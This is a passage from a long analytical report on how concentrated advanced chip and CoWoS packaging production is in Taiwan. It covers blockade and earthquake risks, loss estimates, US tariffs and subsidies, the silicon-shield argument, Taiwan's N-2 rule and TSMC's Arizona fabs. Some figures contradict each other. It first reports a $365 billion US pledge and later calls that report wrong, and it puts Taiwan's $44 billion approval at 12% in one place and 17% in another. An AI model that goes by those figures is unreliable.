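According to Chen's sources, NVIDIA and Apple dominate TSMC's packaging as well as its wafers. Apple's phone chips mostly use a different TSMC packaging method, so NVIDIA's lead in CoWoS is probably larger than that suggests. In mid-2025, Morgan Stanley analysts expected NVIDIA to take about 60% of the world's CoWoS wafers in 2026, Broadcom (which helps Google design its TPUs) about 15% and AMD about 11%. The forecast predates much of the later expansion, but it indicates how little is left for a new chip designer.

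He said in August that TSMC had ten advanced packaging facilities. The main sites are in the same western strip of Taiwan as the fabs, and include Zhunan (just south of Hsinchu), Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan. One of the Tainan plants is a former display factory that TSMC bought from Innolux. The Borecraft trade blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* forecasts that this plant alone will process more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. If that is right, the plant would have about 30% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity.

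In May, 18 TSMC fabs and packaging plants were under construction or had recently broken ground, including five only for packaging (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Symposium*). TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona is due by 2029 (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*).

### Where the overflow goes

TSMC can share CoWoS work with other companies because the steps are separable. AnandTech's *3DFabric* explains that the GPU, the memory and the interposer can all come from different manufacturers. At first, outsourced assemblers mainly took on the later steps, attaching finished units to substrates, while TSMC kept the harder bonding. An assembler that does only the later steps can't replace TSMC if TSMC stops.

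Some assemblers now do more of the process. The investors' estimate from June includes 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at outsourced assemblers, in addition to TSMC's own capacity. That would give the assemblers between a quarter and a third of the total, so customers would depend less on a single company.

The geographical effect is smaller. Even if all the assemblers' new capacity were abroad, Taiwan would still have at least two-thirds of the total, because TSMC's CoWoS plants are all there. The true share must be higher, since ASE and its subsidiary SPIL do most of their advanced packaging in Taiwan. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, has made interposers in Singapore, but an interposer is only one component. Amkor spreads the risk more because its largest advanced plants are in South Korea. Intel also spreads it, with packaging plants in the United States and Malaysia, and is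 offering EMIB-T to customers such as Google and Amazon for their custom chips.

Wei welcomes Intel's progress because the dies Intel packages still come largely from TSMC, so every package Intel completes lets TSMC sell more wafers. This dependence also limits Intel's packaging as a safeguard. If the whole island stopped shipping, a packaging plant in New Mexico would soon run out of TSMC dies. If an earthquake closed the Tainan packaging plants but left the fabs running, Amkor and Intel could take some of the work, though not at once, because a die with contacts laid out for CoWoS generally needs redesigning for EMIB.

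Other packagers also compete with TSMC for the same materials. He expects memory and substrates to be the next shortages. The substrates are built up from an insulating film, ABF, that comes almost entirely from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. EMIB would not relieve a substrate shortage, since it relies on the substrate even more than CoWoS does.

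## The case for building capacity outside Taiwan

The wafers and most of the packaging for AI accelerators come from one strip of western Taiwan. China claims the island, which lies in an earthquake zone. People who want more factories elsewhere argue that no other input to AI is so exposed to a single event. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has called Taiwan's share of high-end chips the biggest single point of failure in the world economy. Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial US embassy in Taipei, said in September that a conflict across the Taiwan Strait could cost more than the Second World War did, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). Some chip buyers will pay more for a second source. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan, and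 that a more resilient supply was worth it.

Some other inputs, such as ASML's EUV machines, are even more concentrated. But if ASML stopped delivering, fabs would keep using the machines they have, and chip output would stop growing rather than collapse, whereas a shutdown at TSMC would halt production of most new accelerators. South Korea's memory plants are the closest comparison because North Korean missiles can reach them, and much of the argument for spreading production applies to them too.

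### How supply could stop

A Bloomberg Economics report reprinted in Insurance Journal (2026) describes how an invasion of Taiwan might unfold. China would probably begin with missile strikes on the island, and possibly on nearby US bases. Many military targets are close to economic centres, so missiles could damage fabs even if China didn't target them. Cyberattacks could cut off a fab's power and water, and engineers might not come to work. China would probably also block the island's ports and airspace, so even an undamaged fab couldn't export anything. Bloomberg's analysts consider an invasion unlikely for now but think the risk is rising.

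China could blockade Taiwan without landing troops. It could announce that ships and aircraft going there were subject to Chinese customs inspection, and send its coast guard to enforce this with the navy close behind. A full blockade would turn back almost everything, while a quarantine, the milder version, would stop only selected ships and planes. US senator Tammy Duckworth thinks China may be more likely to try an economic blockade than an invasion in 2028, and that it could present the move as a maritime safety measure, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026).

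A quarantine's effect on AI would depend largely on whether China inspected planes as well as ships. Accelerators are light and valuable enough to leave Taiwan by air, while fuel and bulk chemicals arrive by sea. If China inspected only ships, chips could keep leaving until the fabs ran short of supplies. Bloomberg's analysts think China might also make planes stop on the mainland for inspection. That would probably halt exports of the newest accelerators at once, because US law keeps those chips out of China and American companies could hardly send them through a Chinese airport.

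In December 2025, Chinese forces rehearsed blocking Taiwan's main ports in an exercise called Justice Mission 2025. On 17 January 2026, a Chinese military drone entered Taiwanese airspace above Pratas, a disputed reef, for the first time. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reports that European officials saw the flight as part of a plan to gain ground in small steps. The December exercise lasted only a couple of days, though, so it is weak evidence that China could keep up a blockade for months, especially if the US Navy tried to break it.

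Fuel may be Taiwan's weakest point. The island imports more than 95% of its energy, and gas generates nearly half of its electricity. The gas arrives by ship as a chilled liquid (LNG), and the law requires only about 11 days' supply in reserve. TSMC uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so the government could in principle keep the fabs running on coal and other sources by cutting off other users. But the fabs' suppliers of chemicals and industrial gases also need electricity, and even a brief power cut can ruin wafers partway through production.

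War with Iran partly tested Taiwan's energy supply in March 2026 by stopping gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar, which ships its gas through the strait, had supplied about a third of Taiwan's LNG. Taiwan bought replacement cargoes elsewhere, and in October TSMC raised its sales forecast for the year. A blockade of Taiwan would be much harder to get around because it would stop ships from every supplier. World Trade Scanner's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* lists Taiwan's plan to buy $44.4 billion of American LNG and crude oil by 2029. Those purchases would help protect Taiwan against disruptions in the Gulf, but a blockade would stop them too.

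Cutting undersea cables would probably slow production rather than stop it. A fab can keep making chips it already has masks for, but without a good connection it can't easily receive new layout files or get remote help from toolmakers. In February 2023 the Matsu islands, which Taiwan governs, lost both of their cables and had very little internet for weeks. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court jailed a Chinese ship's captain for deliberately cutting a cable to the Penghu islands. Taiwan's main island has more than a dozen international cables, so isolating it would take many cuts.

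### What earthquakes have cost so far

An earthquake can disrupt a fab without damaging the building. The machines position patterns to within a few nanometres, so after a strong shock engineers have to check and realign the machines and may have to scrap the wafers inside.

On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck near Taiwan's east coast. TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within 10 hours, and all of it by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce. Newer fabs had more than 80% running within 10 hours, Chen and Lin reported. The fabs kept their power, and the EUV machines were undamaged. TSMC lost about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance, less than 0.5% of the sales it expected that quarter. A rise in electricity prices that spring reduced its profits more, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan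 Earthquake*.

The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost TSMC more. Its epicentre was in Chiayi, close to the leading-edge fabs in Tainan. It may have affected as many as 20,000 wafers in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*. TSMC (2025) put the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, or about 13 hours of that month's revenue, and left its outlook for the year unchanged.

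These two cases give little reason to think that an ordinary strong earthquake would interrupt AI. TSMC's fabs are spread over four cities, and a single earthquake is unlikely to damage all of them badly. A larger one could still disrupt them indirectly, as in 1999, when a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in central Taiwan cut power to the fabs in Hsinchu for several days. TSMC still warns investors in its annual report that a disaster could cause "prolonged disruption" and the loss of important customers. The argument for building abroad depends mainly on the risk of war or blockade, for which there is no comparable record.

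### Estimates of economic loss

The most detailed recent estimates are those of Bloomberg Economics from February 2026. All of them cover the first year.

| Scenario | World GDP | US GDP | China's GDP | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war over Taiwan | −9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | −6.6% | −11% | Advanced electronics output outside China falls 75%; US–China trade ends |
| Blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | Advanced electronics output falls 60%; 50% tariffs between the US and China |
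| Higher tension without a major crisis | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% | 25% tariffs between the US and China |

The analysts started with the chip supply that would be lost. In 2024, Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. They assumed that industries that use chips would cut production in the same proportion, because a car or phone that lacks one chip can't be sold. They then traced the effects to those industries' suppliers, since factories that make fewer cars also buy less metal. Finally, they added the effects of lost trade and falling financial markets.

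The result depends heavily on the assumption that production falls in proportion to chip supply. Companies with chips in stock, or with designs that could use another chip, would lose less. If Taiwan's chips were irreplaceable and every industry that needs chips stopped, the loss in a war would exceed 15% of world GDP. The blockade figure is probably too high, because the analysts assumed that the blockade would last a year but expect that someone would break it or China would end it much sooner. The estimates could also be too low, because they leave out shortages of Chinese minerals and magnets, and the analysts say that a crash in AI shares could be worse than their model implies.

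Estimates differ partly because analysts change these assumptions. In 2024, Bloomberg estimated that a war would cut advanced electronics output by 85%, because it assumed that South Korean production would also suffer severely, according to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*. By June 2026, Bloomberg was estimating that a war would cut world GDP by more than 8% and cost the European Union about $2 trillion, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026).

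In 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or knock-on effects. A July 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that about $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, according to IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Those goods would need another route during a blockade, but the value lost would be much smaller.

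New factories outside Taiwan could prevent only part of these losses. They would help most in a blockade, where the chip shortage would cause most of the damage. In a war, the end of trade between the US and China would hurt even a country with plenty of chips. Bloomberg's analysts expect a war to cut GDP by 23% in South Korea and 14.7% in Japan, so a factory in either country would be a weaker safeguard than one in the United States or Europe.

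A rough calculation shows how much that protection might be worth. A blockade that cut world GDP by 5.3% would cost about $5.9 trillion. If the chance of one were 1% a year, the expected loss would be $59 billion a year, and factories that prevented a quarter of that loss would be worth about $15 billion a year. If the blockade lasted three months and did a quarter of the damage, they would be worth less than $4 billion a year. The 1% chance and the share of losses prevented are only illustrative, but they suggest that even a small risk can justify billions in subsidies, and that the case for tens of billions a year is much less certain.

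### What a stoppage would do to AI

For AI, a stoppage would mean fewer new chips rather than fewer chips. Suppose the world's stock of accelerators is 1 at the start of the year, planned production would add g, and a share f of that production is lost. The stock at the end of the year is then

1 + g(1 − f)

and it falls short of the plan by gf/(1 + g).

If production would have doubled the stock (g = 1) and 90% of that production is lost, the stock ends the year at 1.1 times its starting size instead of 2, or 45% below plan. This example assumes a 90% loss, rather than Bloomberg's 62%, because accelerators depend on TSMC more than other advanced chips do.

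| Planned stock at year end | Length of stoppage | Actual stock at year end | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 1.78 | 11% |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.55 | 23% |
| 2 | 12 months | 1.1 | 45% |
| 3 | 12 months | 1.2 | 60% |

The shortfall grows quickly if production does not recover. If the stock was due to double again in the second year, from 2 to 4, another 90% loss of production would leave it at 1.3, about 68% below plan. The table probably understates the effect of short stoppages. A leading-edge wafer takes months to go through a fab, so a fab that shut down completely would deliver few chips for some time after it reopened. Bloomberg's analysts also expect that restarting exports could take months if the fabs had stood idle.

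The accelerators already in data centres would keep running, apart from the few that fail each year, so people using AI might notice little at first, though the companies that develop it would notice sooner. At the December rate, each month without deliveries would mean about 72,000 fewer Rubin GPUs. Companies would have to divide a nearly fixed stock between training new models and serving customers, and the price of renting accelerators would probably rise sharply. More efficient software would soften the effect by letting them do more with the same chips.

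A stoppage would also favor companies that already owned many accelerators, because newcomers could not buy any. Chinese developers would lose less than American ones to the extent that they use Huawei's mainland-made chips, although Huawei's output is much smaller than NVIDIA's.

### Subsidies and tariffs

Governments can pay companies to build elsewhere or tax their imports, and the United States does both. Its CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories, and the government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for Arizona. A separate tax credit is probably worth more. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of the cost of a factory and its equipment, for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. If all the spending on a $25 billion factory qualified, the credit would be $8.75 billion.

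The main US tariff on chips has barely affected AI so far. Since January 2026, the United States has charged 25% on a narrow range of advanced logic chips and products containing them under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. But it exempts products for American data centres. As a result, $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). The Commerce Department was due to review the exemption by 1 July but had published nothing by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

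In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committed to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. A tariff on accelerators could drive data centres abroad. Stan cites an estimate that ending the exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned capacity. The estimate comes from a trade association whose members, large technology companies, would pay much of the tariff.

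### The agreements with Taiwan

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum of understanding on 15 January 2026. Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan promised at least $250 billion more in credit guarantees, according to TechRound. In return, the United States capped its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%.

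Under the memorandum, any wider chip tariff would also include an allowance for Taiwanese companies that build plants in the United States. A company could import up to 2.5 times a plant's planned capacity tariff-free during construction, and 1.5 times once the plant was finished, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. to Cut Tariffs on Imports from Taiwan* (2026). Because the allowance falls when the plant is finished, a company that wants to keep importing as much tariff-free has a reason to start another. But the allowance gives makers of AI chips little reason to move as long as data centres are exempt.

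Only parts of the deal are in force. A US notice in May put some of the January terms into effect, including caps on car-part and timber duties. It also said that the broader Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed on 12 February, had "not yet entered into force", according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*. The agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their legal procedures, which in Taiwan include a review by the legislature. Since 24 July the United States has also charged a 10% duty on certain Taiwanese goods under another trade law, Section 301. That rate could change after a second investigation, into alleged overcapacity in Taiwanese manufacturing, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

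TSMC has raised its investment pledges faster than these terms have taken effect. Its July pledge brought its planned US investment to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January deal for the increase. On 4 December Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which could bring the total to $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). The threat of tariffs may well have encouraged TSMC, but the company also had commercial reasons to expand because it had more orders than it could fill. The two governments still disagree about how much chipmaking should move, partly because many people in Taiwan believe that the world's dependence on its fabs helps to protect it.

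### Europe, Japan and stockpiles

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. Its largest project with TSMC is a plant in Dresden, to which Germany is contributing €5 billion. The plant will make chips for cars and industry on nodes of 12 nanometres and above, so it will add little to the supply of accelerators.

Japan's programme is more relevant to AI. The government has promised up to ¥1.2 trillion for TSMC's two fabs in Kumamoto, and in February 2026 TSMC said it planned to make 3-nanometre chips in the second. The government is also paying much of the cost of Rapidus, a new Japanese company that intends to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido.

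Stockpiles could be ready much sooner than factories. Three months of Rubin production at the December rate is about 216,000 GPUs, which would cost $6.5 billion even at the H100's price of $30,000 each. But NVIDIA releases a new generation about once a year, so stored chips would lose value quickly, and storing them during a shortage would keep them out of use. It may make more sense to store unpackaged dies and substrates outside Taiwan, near plants that can assemble them. That would keep some deliveries going for a few months if those plants could also get memory.

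## The case for keeping the most advanced production in Taiwan

Taiwan's government accepts TSMC's foreign factories but wants the newest processes and most of the capacity to stay on the island. *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that when TSMC raised its Arizona pledge in July, the cabinet promised land, water and electricity for the plants the company still plans at home. Officials, TSMC's managers and some economists give three reasons for this policy: production in one place is cheaper and faster, the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island from China, and moving the research abroad would harm both Taiwan and the technology.

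### Cheaper chips, sooner

TSMC first puts each new process into production at a "mother fab" and later copies it to other sites. Wu Cheng-wen, Taiwan's science minister, told the legislature on 8 December that the mother fabs for all advanced processes would stay in Taiwan, according to 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). He doubted that TSMC could easily develop future technology in the same way elsewhere. Liao (2026) argues in *Chip competition is getting fierce* that TSMC's real strength is combining customers' demands, process control, equipment and packaging in one system, which rivals would find very hard to copy.

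The learning model used earlier, in which defects fall by 20% each time total output doubles, gives a rough estimate of how much splitting production could lower yields. If TSMC divided a node equally between two sites that did not share process improvements, each would be one doubling behind a single large site. A defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre would become 0.125. The yield of an 8 square centimetre die would fall from 45% to 37%, so each wafer would produce about 24 good dies instead of 29.

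TSMC shares what it learns between sites, so the real loss would be smaller. By early 2025 its Arizona yields were comparable to those in Taiwan, on a process it had already run in Taiwan for years. The efficiency argument is therefore strongest in a node's first years and much weaker once the process is mature.

Splitting production also spreads scarce engineers more thinly. Wu said that about 5,000 people a year complete semiconductor-related master's degrees or doctorates in Taiwan, and that this is too few. TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, says the company's overseas expansion faces a gap in talent management (Chen, 2026). But a shortage of engineers in Taiwan is also a reason for TSMC to build abroad, where it can hire other people.

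Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that the American effort to bring chipmaking home would be expensive and futile. He added that in a war over Taiwan the United States would have much more than chips to worry about. His second point is a fair answer to people who want foreign fabs as insurance against a war, but not to people who fear a blockade.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The argument has four premises:

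1. China would lose heavily if Taiwan's fabs stopped.
2. China could not avoid this loss by capturing the fabs.
3. The United States is more willing to defend Taiwan because it cannot replace the fabs.
4. These effects are large enough to change China's decision.

China needs Taiwan's chips less than it did, at least for AI. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced accelerators to China, and in November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. It has since licensed some sales of the H200, which TSMC makes, but Huawei's accelerators are made on the mainland. If AI were the only consideration, a stoppage might even look attractive to Beijing, since it would probably hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones.

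But the export controls cover only part of what China buys. Customers based in China provided 11% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. In 2025 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi launched a processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process. Chinese factories also assemble iPhones and other exports that use TSMC's chips. China would still lose a great deal without TSMC's chips, but mostly outside AI, and it will lose less as SMIC improves.

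Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, concluded in 2025 that the United States should let Chinese companies buy from TSMC again and instead tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. This would restore some of China's dependence on TSMC, but it would also give Chinese AI developers better chips, which the export controls are meant to prevent.

China probably could not run Taiwan's leading-edge fabs if it captured them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable, because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its EUV machines in Taiwan remotely. Engineers might also flee or refuse to work.

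China might still keep some older production lines running for a while, study the machines and question the staff. Its own tools are also improving. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips. This premise looks sound today but may not hold for another decade or two.

Even so, if China couldn't run the fabs after an invasion, the United States would lose access to them too. China would have no hope of gaining working fabs by invading, but it claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed. *Broken Nest* (2021), by the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that Beijing would be certain of losing them. Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, replied in 2022 that this was unnecessary because the plants could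 not run without foreign equipment. The threat would also be hard to believe, since Taiwan would have to wreck its most valuable industry at the moment of defeat.

Some American politicians have suggested that the United States would not fight for fabs it could replace. Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, said in 2023 that he would commit to defending Taiwan only until the United States no longer depended on its chips. Many people in Taiwan fear that each new fab in Arizona makes this position more popular.

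There is some reason to doubt that American support for Taiwan depends so much on chips. When China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, even though TSMC was only nine years old and well behind the leading chipmakers. American strategists also care about Taiwan's position between Japan and the Philippines, and about whether allies would still trust American promises. These reasons would remain if the fabs moved, but chips could still make the difference in a close decision.

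Dependence might also make the United States more cautious. If a war would destroy the fabs, a president who needs their chips has a reason to avoid fighting and look for a settlement with Beijing. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in 2025 that if Taiwan made nearly all the chips, the United States would struggle to get the ones it needed to defend the island. Critics who want the United States to stay out of a war worry instead that dependence could draw it into one. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns of this danger.

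**Would any of this change Beijing's decision?** Suppose China's leaders value control of Taiwan at V and expect to win it with probability p. An attack would cost them C in lives, trade and sanctions, and a further S from the loss of chips. Attacking looks worthwhile to them if

pV > C + S

Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values taking Taiwan at V = 100, has a p = 0.5 chance of success, and expects war to cost it C = 45 apart from chip losses, S. If S is 10, the expected gain of 50 is less than the total cost of 55, and China holds back. If S falls to 3, the total cost is 48 and China attacks. But if C were 60, China would hold back even without chip losses. Chip losses therefore affect the decision only when it is already close. Foreign fabs could also raise p, if they made the United States less likely to intervene. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cut China's GDP by 11%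 in its first year. That figure includes lost trade and falling markets as well as chips, which suggests that C is already large.

Nobody can observe how China's leaders weigh these costs. They may have held off attacking because of the shield, or because they fear the US Navy or doubt their own army. The shield may well add something to deterrence, but the evidence is too weak to justify relying on it alone.

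### Keeping research at home

Fears of "hollowing out" concern Taiwan's economy and technology as well as its defence. Toolmakers and university partners might follow if TSMC moved its research abroad, and later manufacturing processes could then start there as well. Taiwan would lose its best-paid industry and much of its bargaining power. The technology could suffer too, because experienced teams are slow to rebuild and some engineers would not move.

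So far Taiwan's chip industry has grown while TSMC has built abroad. Its semiconductor output was about NT$4.3 trillion in 2023, and the US envoy Raymond Greene, quoted by Focus Taiwan, cited a projection of NT$8.4 trillion for 2026. This is only limited evidence that building abroad doesn't weaken the industry at home, because the AI boom explains much of the growth and most of the foreign fabs are not yet running. Taiwan may also have too much invested in chips already. An American scholar urged Taiwan to keep resources for other industries while expanding chip production with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should diversify as chip sector expands overseas* (2026).

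### Taiwan's limit on exporting new processes

Taiwan's government says TSMC may use a process abroad only if that process is at least two generations behind the company's best one in Taiwan, a rule officials call N-2, where N is the newest generation. The policy has changed several times. In early 2025 the then economics minister dismissed an earlier two-generation limit as "old-time rules", according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*. By March another minister had promised to apply N-1, a gap of one generation, as TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025) reported. In December 2025 the deputy science minister, Lin Fa-jeng, told legislators that the rule was N-2 (TVBS News' *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards* (2025)).

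No law contains either formula. Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, in the text published by the Ministry of Economic Affairs, requires companies to get approval before making certain foreign investments, depending on the country, the technology or the amount. The ministry can refuse approval or add conditions if an investment would affect national security or harm the economy. It can also order a company to correct or withdraw an investment it has already made. *Corporate Double Exposure* (Lee, 2025) describes this as a discretionary system that may turn companies into instruments of national policy.

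On 8 December 2026 Wu confirmed that N-2 was not in writing. The premier, Cho Jung-tai, said government and industry had a tacit understanding that core technology would stay in Taiwan. The opposition legislator Liu Shu-pin objected that without a legal basis or penalties, companies could move out if Taiwan became unstable. The maximum fine under the amended statute is a little over $30,000, which Global Taiwan Institute's *Rethinking Taiwan's Investment Security Strategy* describes as too small to deter a large company. The government has a stronger tool in its power to refuse approval, and it also has a representative on TSMC's board.

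It is also unclear how to count generations. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production in Arizona in 2027. Whether this satisfies N-2 depends partly on whether A16, a 1.6-nanometre process, counts as a separate generation. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* describes A16 as a 2-nanometre process with power delivered from the back of the chip.

| Assumption about Taiwan in 2027 | Generations ahead of 3 nm | Does Arizona satisfy N-2? |
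|---|---|---|
| A16 is a version of 2 nm, and A14 has not started | 1 | No |
| A16 is a separate generation | 2 | Yes |
| A16 is a version of 2 nm, but A14 has started | 2 | Yes |

Wu said that Taiwan would begin 1.4-nanometre production, the process TSMC calls A14, in the second half of 2027, but TSMC has scheduled it for 2028. He also described each new generation as roughly 0.7 times the size of the last. By that measure, the generations are 3, 2.1 and 1.5 nanometres, and the 1.6-nanometre A16 is less than a full step. Lin gave a still looser example, saying that TSMC could export 1.6-nanometre technology once it had developed 1.2 or 1.4 nanometres in Taiwan, although 1.4 is at most one generation ahead of 1.6.

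Because the rule leaves so much room for interpretation, it probably slows the move of advanced production abroad rather than preventing it. In March 2026 the ministry approved 3-nanometre production at TSMC's second Japanese fab, which is due to open in 2028 with a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*, 2026). By July it had approved $44 billion for TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, according to 中央社's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). That is only about 12% of the $365 billion TSMC has pledged in the United States, so the ministry could still slow most of the programme. The extra Arizona fabs announced in July will test the rule, as Fortune (2026) reported that they would make chips at 2 nanometres and below.

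### Proposals to split production

In September 2025 Lutnick proposed a "50-50" split, in which the United States would make about half the chips it uses and Taiwan would supply the rest. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her negotiators had not discussed the idea and would not agree to it. When the two sides signed their trade memorandum in January 2026, Lutnick spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Cheng called impossible.

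President Donald Trump said in July that the United States would have half of the world's chipmaking capacity by 2028. Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economics minister, answered that TSMC had 16 fabs and packaging plants under way or planned in Taiwan and that the United States could never match that number, according to 科技新報's *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

These targets measure different things, since half of the chips Americans use is far less than half of the world's capacity. A count of TSMC's plants gives a rough idea of what is likely. TSMC has 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and plans 13 more there, and the U.S. Department of Commerce expected the July pledge to bring the company's American total to 12. If TSMC builds them all, the United States would have 12 out of 44, or 27%. Four more from December's pledge would raise that to a third. Plants differ in size,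 but TSMC estimated in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have a similar share, about 30%, of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below. A half share by 2028 is out of reach, but a third of the newest capacity some years later is plausible and would already test Taiwan's policy.

### What buyers are doing

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taipei in May that the company was spending $100 billion a year in Taiwan, "going to 150 billion", up from $10 billion to $15 billion four or five years earlier. Reuters' *Nvidia to spend $150 billion a year in Taiwan* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that he did not say how many years the spending would last. Most of the spending, which Reuters called investment, is probably payment for chips, packaging and servers. The Next Web's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang calls Taiwan the 'epicentre' of the AI revolution* (2026) likewise treats it as supply-chain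 spending and a sign of dependence.

Other commitments will be harder to reverse. NVIDIA is building a Taiwan headquarters for 4,000 employees, due to open in 2030, and AMD plans to invest more than $10 billion in Taiwan's AI industry. TSMC is turning former sugarcane fields in Chiayi into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026).

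The same buyers are also paying for factories elsewhere. In 2025 NVIDIA said it would produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States within four years. In July 2026 Huang visited a new Wistron plant in Texas, where he said Taiwan had saved the American chip industry (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan saved U.S. chip industry*, 2026). He also said Taiwanese companies were expanding in America by choice and that nobody needed to "point a gun" at them (Lee, *Jensen Huang says no need to 'point a gun' at Taiwan*, 2026).

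Buyers' spending is good evidence that Taiwan is still the best place to get accelerators quickly, but much weaker evidence that the concentration is safe. A stoppage would hit NVIDIA's main competitors too, so NVIDIA would gain little in normal years by paying more for a second source. Much of the damage would also fall on people who don't buy accelerators, such as car workers whose factories had run out of chips.

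## How quickly production can be moved

TSMC has been building fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, since 2021, and one already makes leading-edge chips in volume. The site is the best available evidence of how long it takes to move such production out of Taiwan and how much the new fabs still depend on Taiwan once they are running.

### Arizona since 2020

In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Arizona that would make 5-nanometre chips from 2024. By December 2022 TSMC (2022) had raised its commitment to about $40 billion. The first fab would now make 4-nanometre chips, still from 2024, and a second, already under construction, would make 3-nanometre chips from 2026. In April 2024 plans for a third fab raised the commitment to $65 billion. TSMC added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce puts the total at $265 billion.

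President Trump put TSMC's commitment at $365 billion at the ground-breaking ceremony on 4 December, but TSMC told Reuters afterwards that its commitment had not changed, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Stimson's report of a surprise $100 billion was therefore wrong. The American plan remains at 12 plants, which would be 27% of TSMC's advanced plants if it builds everything it has planned. Taiwan's government has approved $44 billion, about 17% of the total commitment. TSMC has no firm schedule for spending the July addition. Wei told analysts that the pace would depend on the market and on customers' demand.

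| Arizona fab | Process | Construction began | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | April 2021 | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | By December 2022 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | April 2025 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not announced | Early work in 2026 | No firm date |
| Fifth | Not announced | December 2026 | No date |

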